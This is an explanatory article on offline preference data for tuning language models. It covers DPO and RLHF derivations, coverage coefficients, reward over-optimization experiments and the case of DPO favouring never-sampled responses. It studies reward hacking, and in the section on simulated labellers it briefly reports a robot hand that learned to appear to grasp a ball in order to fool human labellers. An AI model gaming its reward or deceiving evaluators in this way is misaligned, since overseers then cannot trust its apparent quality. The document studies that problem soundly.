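# Offline Preference Datasets and Distribution Shift

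## Fixed comparison data, the trained policy and the test it faces

Preference tuning is one of the last stages in making a language model. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions, collect judgements about which of two responses people prefer, and adjust the model to produce the preferred kind more often. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came to public notice with ChatGPT. An offline preference dataset is a set of these comparisons that is complete before training begins and does not change during training.

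Distribution shift means that the cases a system handles differ from the cases in its data. Preference tuning itself causes some of this shift. The comparisons cover text that some model wrote earlier, but training changes what the model writes, and people then judge the new text. If the stored responses are short, plain summaries, the labels provide little evidence about long, chatty ones, so a model that training has pushed towards long, chatty summaries may do well or badly.

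### How a comparison comes about

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the DPO training method, gives the simplest recipe for collecting comparison data. A prompt x, which theory papers call a context, is drawn from a distribution ρ, a model writes two responses to it, and a person picks one. The model is a policy, a rule that gives every possible response y a probability π(y | x). In this recipe, the model is the reference policy π_ref, the fixed model from which tuning starts, which developers have usually already trained on example answers.

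Real preference datasets can mix responses from several sources. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which came from the policy in training, the policy it had started from, various baselines, and the people who wrote the posts. The distribution of stored responses therefore needs its own symbol. *The Importance of Online Data*, by Song, Swamy and colleagues, uses μ(y | x), which may or may not equal π_ref. The two distributions can differ widely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the data for two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, which paired winning responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with losing ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lambert adds that in most of the popular datasets for DPO, a strong language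 model, not a person, chose the winners.

Five things can vary separately: the prompts in the dataset (ρ), the stored responses (μ), the responses of the policy being trained (π), the prompts at test time, and the standard used to pick the winning response. DPO's own summarisation experiment separated most of them. Rafailov and colleagues reused the Reddit comparisons, whose responses came from a different model than the one they started with, though the two had similar training. They tested the tuned policy on Reddit posts and then on news articles. Hired labellers had supplied the training labels, but GPT-4 gave most of the verdicts at test time.

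Even people applying the same standard often disagree about comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers carefully, yet the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

Sometimes the model that wrote the stored responses is unavailable outside the original laboratory, as with Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 dialogues. For that dataset, Rafailov and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf model to imitate the preferred responses and used the result as π_ref. This brings the reference policy closer to μ but can't make the two equal.

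### From comparisons to a reward

Most of the theory assumes that a hidden number r(x, y), the reward, stands for how good a response is, and that people pick winners by the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 raises that to 95%. The model rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

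The next step in RLHF is to fit a reward model r̂, a network that scores single responses. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y₊) − r̂(x, y₋)) over the dataset, where y₊ is the winner of a stored pair and y₋ is the loser. Because the average covers only stored pairs, the fit is best for responses that μ produces often. For a response that μ almost never produces, the score depends on what the network extrapolates from other text.

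The policy then has to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. The usual objective is

J(π) = average over x from ρ and y from π of r(x, y), minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from π. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues include the term to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its output close to the text the reward model was trained on.

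This objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. For each prompt, put both terms under one average over y from π:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = −β log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

The product π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) is positive, but over all responses it doesn't add up to 1. Call its sum over every possible response Z(x) and divide by it:

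π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective for the prompt is now −β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when its two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π_opt, which gives each response its reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalised.

The exponential can turn a modest preference into near certainty. If the reference policy writes two responses equally often and one has a reward 1 higher than the other, people pick the better one 73% of the time. At β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries, the optimal policy writes the better response 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, their default elsewhere, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1. The same exponential applies to any error in the reward.

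### DPO without a reward model

RLHF approaches π_opt by trial and error, commonly with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization): the policy writes responses, r̂ scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. DPO avoids the sampling by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

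Nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over every string the model could produce. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β log(π_opt(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π_opt(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)) )

The chance of each label now depends on policies alone. Replace the unknown π_opt by a trainable policy π, and choose π to make the stored labels as likely as possible. The DPO loss is the average over stored comparisons of

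−log σ( β log(π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − β log(π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)) )

Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) serves as the reward and is called the implicit reward.

### Which steps need the reward everywhere

The formula for π_opt gives the best policy for any reward function, whether or not the reward is accurate. But Z(x) sums over all responses, including those nobody has ever sampled, so overrating one response lowers the probability of all the others. For π_opt to be the best policy under people's actual preferences, the reward must be correct, up to a constant for each prompt, on every response that π_ref could generate.

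Solving for the reward and cancelling Z(x) are algebraic steps that hold for any pair of responses, whether or not they are in the dataset, as long as π_ref gives each response nonzero probability.

The gap appears when the stored labels replace π_opt. The loss contains π only at stored responses, so minimizing it can bring the implicit reward close to the true reward there, on average over μ, but does not directly constrain π anywhere else. Yet the claim that DPO finds the same policy as RLHF requires the two rewards to match at every response to every prompt. Song and colleagues call this equivalence folklore because supervised learning can at most offer accuracy on average over the data, and a guarantee at every point is unrealistic. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) informally describe the requirement as a need for infinite data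 covering the whole space of prompts and responses.

RLHF with a reward model also has a gap when r̂ replaces r in the objective, because r̂ scores the policy's own responses but was fitted to labels on stored ones. It has one advantage over DPO, because it samples responses from π during training. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an expectation under π, so RLHF can estimate it from these samples, whereas the DPO loss evaluates the log-ratio only at stored responses.

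An identity that Xiong and colleagues use shows where errors do their damage. Let π̂ be the exact optimum for the learned reward r̂. Its shortfall against the true optimum is

J(π_opt) − J(π̂) = E_opt(r − r̂) + E_π̂(r̂ − r) − β · KL(π_opt ‖ π̂)

where E_opt averages over responses from the true optimum, E_π̂ averages over responses from the tuned policy, and the KL term is an average over prompts. The policy loses by underrating what the best policy would write, and by overrating what it writes itself. The stored distribution μ appears in neither average. Overrating is the harder of the two to control, because π̂ puts its probability exactly where r̂ is high, and a score may be high by mistake. That is how over-optimization comes about, in which true quality falls while the learned measure of quality keeps improving. Much of the theory answers with pessimism, which means scoring a response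 by a low estimate of its reward where the data leave it uncertain.

### Density ratios and the coverage coefficient

To carry an error from the stored responses over to the policy's own, weight each response by the density ratio

w(x, y) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

An average over the trained policy π equals an average over the data distribution μ with each response weighted by the ratio π/μ. If this ratio is near 1 everywhere, a reward that is accurate on the data is also accurate on the policy's responses. Where it is large, the policy favors responses that have few labels in the data.

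The coverage coefficient is the average of this ratio under the policy itself:

C(π) = average over x from ρ and y from π of π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

The coefficient C(π) equals 1 when π and μ coincide and is larger otherwise. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it with π_ref in place of μ because their responses come from the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute reward error under π is at most the square root of the product of C(π) and the mean squared error on the stored responses.

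If the reference policy writes a particular response to a prompt once in 10,000 samples and the tuned policy writes it half the time, the density ratio for that response is 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000. A dataset of 10,000 pairs for this prompt, all sampled from the reference policy, contains 20,000 responses. The response appears about twice on average, and there is a 13.5% chance that it doesn't appear at all. The dataset therefore contains only about two human choices involving a response that makes up half of the tuned policy's output for this prompt. If the response appears in two comparisons and people like it exactly as well as the alternatives, it still has a one in four chance of winning both.

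If the other half of the policy's output keeps its old proportions, the coverage coefficient is about 2,500. Suppose the learned reward is too high by 1 on the rare response and correct on all the rest. The root-mean-square error on stored responses is then 0.01, which looks excellent, but the average error under the tuned policy is 0.5, almost exactly the maximum the bound allows. At β = 0.1, such an error is also more than enough to produce the policy in the example. If all the other responses have equal rewards, a false reward advantage of 0.92 is enough to raise the rare response's probability from 1 in 10,000 to one half.

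The KL divergence for this policy is 3.9 in natural-log units, which would do little to alert a researcher. Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 in their film-review experiment, so 3.9 would seem a modest departure.

Real datasets hold far fewer pairs per prompt than the example does. The film-review experiment sampled four responses for each of 25,000 prompts, which gave six pairs per prompt. However, a network can apply what it learns from one summary to a similar one, or from one prompt to another, and a habit with a frequency of one in 10,000 would appear about ten times in that experiment's 100,000 responses. Long texts almost never recur word for word, so "a response" is better understood as a kind of response, such as a summary that ends in a question. The coefficient doesn't account for how far networks generalise across such kinds, so it will often make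 the situation look worse than it is.

Theorems differ in which policies the data must cover. The strictest condition, which Song and colleagues call global coverage, bounds the density ratio by a single constant for all policies and all responses. Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of method. In the first, the amount of data needed grows with the worst coverage coefficient among all candidate policies. In the second, it grows only with the coefficient of the policy the method is meant to match. The second kind is far more useful, because a large set of candidates always includes some policy that produces responses missing from the data.

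### What counts as better

Researchers judge a tuned policy in several ways, and one of the common ones never looks at what the policy writes.

A human win rate measures how often people prefer the policy's fresh responses to those of a baseline. Stiennon and colleagues used the human-written summaries as the baseline. Their tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. The win rate depends on the baseline and on incidental features of style, such as length. The tuned models wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their win rate by about five points.

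Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, many papers use a judge model instead. This also tests the policy's own responses, but by a new standard. Rafailov and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries. People chose DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 favored DPO when told to pick a concise summary, choosing it 54% of the time, but favored PPO when asked only which summary covered the important points better, choosing DPO 47% of the time.

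With a simulated true reward, experimenters know exactly what standard the policy is judged by. They choose a scoring program, use it to label the training pairs, and later score the policy's new responses with the same program. In the film-review experiment, the program was a sentiment classifier, and the policy had to continue reviews in a positive tone. Experimenters can easily compute the true reward of any response, including responses far from the data. However, the program is a substitute for people, who may be less consistent and harder to please.

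Held-out comparisons are the exception. The researcher sets aside some labelled pairs and counts how often the reward model, or DPO's implicit reward, ranks the winner above the loser. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) builds its theory on the error rate for new pairs from the same source as the training pairs. Both responses in each pair come from stored data rather than from the policy being tested, so accuracy can stay high while the policy's output gets worse. In the example above, only about two held-out pairs in 10,000 would contain the response that makes up half of the policy's output, so a reward model that misjudged that response would lose almost no accuracy.

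### Who writes and who labels

The remaining choice is where the training responses and the preference judgments on them come from. This gives three regimes, which the terms "online" and "offline" don't reliably distinguish.

| Regime | Who writes the responses used in training | Who judges them | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored responses only | Whichever models or people wrote the dataset | The labels already in the dataset | "Offline" |
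| New responses, old labels | The policy in training | A reward model fitted to the dataset | "Online" for Song and colleagues; "offline" for Huang and colleagues |
| New responses, new labels | The policy in training, or a recent version of it | People or a judge model, asked afresh | "Online" for Xiong and colleagues; "offline" for Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers worked in large batches |

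Ordinary DPO trains only on stored responses, while standard RLHF trains on new responses scored by a reward model that was trained on old labels. Both algorithms can also be used with other kinds of data. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, point out that DPO can train on new responses if there is a way to compare them. Their survey calls training online if a source of preferences, or an approximation to one, is available during training, so a reward model trained on old labels is enough. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reserve "online" for training that collects additional preference data. In the second paper, each round samples from the current policy and updates the reward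 estimate with new preferences.

The terminology is disputed, but new responses and new labels provide different information. New responses show what the policy now produces and how far it has moved, but scoring them with a reward model trained on old labels adds no information about what people prefer. If the reward model overrates a response, scoring it again repeats the error, and only a new label can correct it.

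New labels cost money and take time. Lambert describes a small contract for human comparisons, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer may have to discard much of the early data. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic and Meta gave labellers a new model roughly every week. The policy keeps changing between batches, so even the newest labels are somewhat out of date by the time they are used in training. "On-policy" data strictly come from the policy at the current training step, but Lambert notes that people in preference work also use the term more loosely for responses from the current family of models.

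## OpenAI's simulated-labeller experiment: true quality against distance from the reference policy

Researchers had often seen over-optimization, but nobody had measured it carefully, because people would have to make a huge number of judgements to detect small differences in quality at many points along a curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI replaced the human labellers with a large reward model, which let them track "true" quality well past the point where it began to fall.

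### The gold model and its imitators

The "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project on training models to follow instructions. A GPT-3 policy, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. The experiment used 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the other 10,000 to measure how well the proxies predicted the labels.

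Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. The other method, reinforcement learning with PPO, changes the weights. The gold model also scored the results, but its scores were not used in the optimization.

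One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had nearly four times the sponge answer's proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for a single question can therefore fluctuate widely as the number of responses grows, and clean curves appear only in averages over many questions.

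### Where the curves peak

The horizontal axis is the distance from the reference policy, d = √KL. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the average gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold scores. The coefficient a sets how steeply quality climbs at first, and b sets how strongly the decline offsets that climb. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They trust the reinforcement learning formula less near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

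For best-of-n, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.16, round numbers chosen for illustration, quality peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of one standard deviation. That is a KL of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per question. At 60,000 samples the gain has fallen only to 0.93. Losing all of it would take a KL of 25, or some 200 billion samples per question, so it is hard to lose the whole gain with best-of-n.

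With reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b · d, and falls to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, again for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.5 at a KL of about 55 and returns to zero at a KL of about 400. PPO can keep increasing the distance simply by training for longer.

Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to degrade it, so the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimization. When true quality is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

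### More labels, a larger proxy and a KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher peaks, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every proxy size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came entirely from a smaller b. The peak is very sensitive to b, which appears inside an exponential. In the illustration above, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to a KL of about 400. A larger policy made little difference. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position and so gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

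More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size barely beat guessing, which gives a prediction loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, and 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one after repeating the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the best average gold score at any n up to 8,192. That peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a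 straight line in M. A plain log M explained 99.0%, so the result is only weak evidence for the square root. The experiment also added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so it can't separate the effect of more labels from that of a wider range of prompts.

Their theory treats optimization as picking the best of many random draws. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of m draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. The KL of best-of-n is close to log n, which is why early gains grow with √KL. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels give no reason to prefer any response outside that set. The number of comparisons therefore puts its own ceiling on the gain, which stays below

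σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of rewards, K is the KL allowed and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once the data set the limit, squaring the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference policy, with or without a KL penalty. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

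### The same rise and fall without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether overoptimization also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, and in two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The three differ only in the loss they apply to the margin z between the implicit rewards of the winning and losing responses. DPO uses −log σ(z), which keeps falling as the margin widens. IPO uses (z − 1)², which penalizes margins above or below 1. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once the margin reaches 1.

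They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. For all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference policy increased. When the KL penalty was weak, most runs did best after 25% of the first pass through the data, or about 23,000 comparisons, then got worse as the KL kept growing. The decline began before any comparison was repeated, so memorizing repeated examples can't be the cause.

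The smallest model moved furthest from its reference, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters it declined little or not at all. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the other 2022 formula, a quadratic in √KL, fitted about equally well. The data therefore show that win rate rises and then falls with distance from the reference, but not which of the two 2022 formulas describes this better.

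Length explains at most part of the decline. The weaker models' implicit rewards tracked summary length more closely, but a version of DPO that corrects for length still over-optimized. The usual training statistics did not predict the decline either. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on stored pairs had no discernible relation to the win rate.

Unlike OpenAI's experiment, this one used people to label the training pairs and GPT-4 to judge the results, so some of the fall could reflect differences in how people and GPT-4 judge responses.

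### Why quality rises before it falls

Noise in the proxy score alone would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

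Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put this into a bound. Let L be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the distribution of prompts and responses that produced its training data. For a policy π facing its own test prompts,

|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ C · √L, with C = √(1 + χ²)

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average, over the training distribution, of (w − 1)², where w is the probability of a prompt and response under the policy's distribution divided by their probability under the training distribution. If both distributions have the same prompts, 1 + χ² is the coverage coefficient of the previous section, and the proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality in the same way. Tang and colleagues add a factor for prompts, so that C is at most C_prompt · C_policy, where C_prompt depends only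 on how far the test prompts differ from the labelled ones, and C_policy on how far the policy has moved on the worst-affected prompt.

The hump follows from subtracting the possible error from the learned reward. Suppose the learned scores of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and √L is 0.05. A policy that optimizes this score under a KL penalty, and ends at a KL of K, has an average learned score of √(2K), while C = exp(K). The bound then guarantees a true reward of at least

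√(2K) − 0.05 · exp(K)

This floor rises to 1.65 at a KL of about 2.2 and returns to zero just above 4. At first, the score improves quickly while the policy's responses still resemble the data. Later, the same gain in score comes with a much larger loss of coverage.

The floor is a worst case, though, and actual quality usually declines much more slowly. The bound is also symmetric, so the learned reward could be too low or too high by the same amount, although optimization favors responses whose scores are too high. In Aouad and colleagues' model, if the proxy gives every response its expected reward given the labels, quality never declines and the gain levels off.

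In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and co-authors prove that low training error does not guarantee low regret, the gap between a policy's true reward and the best achievable. This is compatible with the bound because C depends on a policy that doesn't exist until after the optimization.

Suppose the rare response from the previous section is worth 0.5 less than the alternatives, but its learned reward is 0.5 higher than theirs. √L is again only 0.01, yet at β = 0.05 the tuned policy produces the bad response 69% of the time. If the reference policy produces it only once in a million samples, the tuned policy produces it 2% of the time. A small enough error is harmless here, but the threshold shrinks exponentially as β falls.

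For some errors in the learned reward, no KL penalty is strong enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper, studies heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common than any exponential decay would allow. Moving a small probability q onto responses that the reference policy writes with probability p adds roughly q · log(1/p) to the KL divergence. With heavy tails, log(1/p) grows more slowly than the size of the error, so a policy can gain unlimited learned reward with almost no KL divergence. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead penalizes χ² divergence, which increases far more under such moves.

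In practice, a more accurate judge can also be less useful for training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judge models on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories, then used each judge to label new stories from a policy in training. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge on stored pairs more often than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Within one training run, a judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than its later version with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

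### Reweighting the stored comparisons

If the trouble is that stored responses have the wrong frequencies, one remedy is to reweight them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, start from how DPO restrains the policy. Write m for the difference between the winner's and the loser's log(π/π_ref). Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately

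log 2 − (β/2) · average of m + (β²/8) · average of m²

The middle term pushes preferred responses above rejected ones, and the last term restrains the policy. When the pairs come from the current policy, the last term pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. With stored pairs, it restrains the policy only on the stored responses, and it acts less like a KL penalty as the policy moves away from them.

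Their method multiplies each pair's loss by

w = π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x) · π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)

The weighting uses two ratios to imitate a dataset in which the current policy wrote both responses. If the stored pairs came from π_ref, the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on fresh pairs labelled by the same labeller.

This holds only on average, and the variance is high. For example, the reference policy writes the rare response from the previous section once in 10,000 samples, while the tuned policy writes it half the time. A pair containing that response and an ordinary one has a weight of about 2,500, while a pair of ordinary responses has a weight of 0.25. In 10,000 stored pairs, about two contain the rare response, and they account for two-thirds of the total weight. Long responses increase the variance because the ratios multiply token by token. Making each of 200 tokens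 just 2% more probable multiplies the probability of the whole response by more than 50.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight. Their best cap was about 2.7, with a win rate of around 92% on summaries. This cap gives up most of the original idea, since a pair that would have had a weight of 2,500 without it now counts for about a thousandth of that. The main remaining effect is to shrink small weights. The average ratio fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs had any influence and learning slowed to a halt. They describe this as a kind of automatic early stopping.

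Weighted DPO worked on summaries. The experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy for two passes through the data, with a gold reward model as both labeller and judge. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the corrected versions tested peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined. Weighted DPO kept improving or stayed flat, with a much lower KL divergence from the reference policy. A method that adds a χ² penalty also avoided the decline.

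Gains elsewhere were smaller. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 judged the weighted policy's answers better than the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for plain DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, the win rate was 6.3% for the weighted policy, 5.8% for plain DPO and 6.9% for the χ² method. Weighting can't supply labels for kinds of responses that are missing from the dataset.

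### What a simulated labeller can't show about people

A policy can go wrong by exploiting differences between the reward model and the labels, or between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues state that their experiment captures only the first. As an example of the second, they describe a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Human labellers can be fooled this way, but the experiment can't reproduce the error because the gold model's score defines success. The experiment's curves may therefore be too optimistic about policies that get better at producing convincing answers.

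The gold model's labels were also always consistent, whereas human labellers often disagree. Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels by sampling them at random from the gold model, with the odds set by the difference in score. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but the √(log M) pattern still held. But random mistakes average out as the data grow, while a habit that human labellers share, such as preferring longer answers, does not.

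Another worry is that gold and proxy models often share an origin. OpenAI's were all GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues note that correlations between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings. If a proxy shares the gold model's mistakes, a policy that exploits them won't lose gold score for doing so.

The gold model, like the proxy, can become less reliable as the policy changes. The gold judge in Raychev and colleagues' experiment agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but this is no evidence of how well it judges stories from a heavily optimized policy. One of the policies it rated highly opened 94% of its stories with the same line. When a larger judge model compared the best policies from the direct and the reasoning judges on 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the direct judges' policies in 42, close to an even split.

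## Three responses, one never sampled: how DPO can favour what the data omit

DPO can fit every stored comparison perfectly and still produce a bad policy. Song and colleagues prove this with an example that has no prompt and only three possible responses. The reference policy never generates the third response.

### Equal loss, infinite divergence

The reference policy gives the first two responses probability 1/2 each and the third probability 0. Song and colleagues leave the other numbers general. Setting β = 1 and the true rewards for the first two responses to ln 1.5 (about 0.41) and ln 0.5 (about −0.69) makes the normalising sum 1/2 · 1.5 + 1/2 · 0.5 = 1, so the best policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0).

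Now multiply the first two probabilities by exp(−0.1), which is about 0.905, and give the remainder to the third response. The result is about (0.679, 0.226, 0.095). Because the third response never appears in the data, the DPO loss depends only on

log(π(y₁)/0.5) − log(π(y₂)/0.5) = log(π(y₁)/π(y₂))

Multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves this ratio at 3. Both policies therefore correctly predict that people prefer the first response 75% of the time.

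| Policy | First | Second | Third | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.13 |
| Scaled by exp(−0.1) | 0.679 | 0.226 | 0.095 | 0.562 | Infinite |
| Scaled by 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 0.99 | 0.562 | Infinite |

The KL divergence is infinite because it contains the term 0.095 · log(0.095/0). The scaled policies therefore score minus infinity on the objective J. More labels wouldn't help, because every comparison is between the same two responses. IPO has the same weakness, since its loss also fixes only the ratio of the two stored responses' probabilities.

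### Testing the assumptions

The score of minus infinity comes entirely from the penalty. If the third response is exactly as bad as the second, the average true reward of the policy scaled by exp(−0.1) drops only from 0.13 to 0.05.

Real language models also never assign a response a probability of exactly zero, because they turn unbounded scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, whose output is always positive. If the reference policy writes the third response once in a billion samples, the KL divergence of the same scaled policy is about 1.8 instead of infinite. But a dataset of ordinary size would not contain the response, so the loss on that dataset would still not account for it.

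Song and colleagues also assume that DPO has learned well on the data, meaning that its implicit reward, including the constant for the prompt, has a mean squared error of at most ε on responses from the reference policy. In the example, scaling the policy by exp(−0.1) makes the implicit reward 0.1 too low for both stored responses, so ε = 0.01. This assumption is stronger than comparisons can guarantee, because they don't determine the constant. If the constant is free, even the policy that produces the third response 99% of the time has zero error. Under the stricter condition, the construction can move a share of 1 − exp(−√ε/β) of the probability to the third response. For ε = 0.01, that is 9.5% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1.

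A second construction in the same paper does not need a response with zero probability. The reference policy produces one response with probability 1/n⁴, and the implicit reward overrates it by n, so the mean squared error is only 1/n². With n = 10, the overrated response appears once in 10,000 samples, as in the earlier example. If all responses have equal true rewards and β = 1, the resulting policy produces it 69% of the time.

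Each construction proves only that some policy meets the error condition and fails, not that training would end at that policy. In the analysis of *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), responses outside the data keep their original probability.

Whether unseen responses gain probability under DPO evidently depends on details such as the starting point and how the policy represents probabilities. Suppose each response has its own logit, and training takes plain gradient steps. Each step raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the winner's probability always rises. If all responses start out equally likely, the unseen ones can't gain. However, when Song and colleagues ran DPO on 500 unrelated responses, with comparisons covering half of them, the unseen half gained probability on average.

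### Global and local coverage

In symbols, global coverage with constant C_glo means that, for every policy π, every prompt and every response,

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

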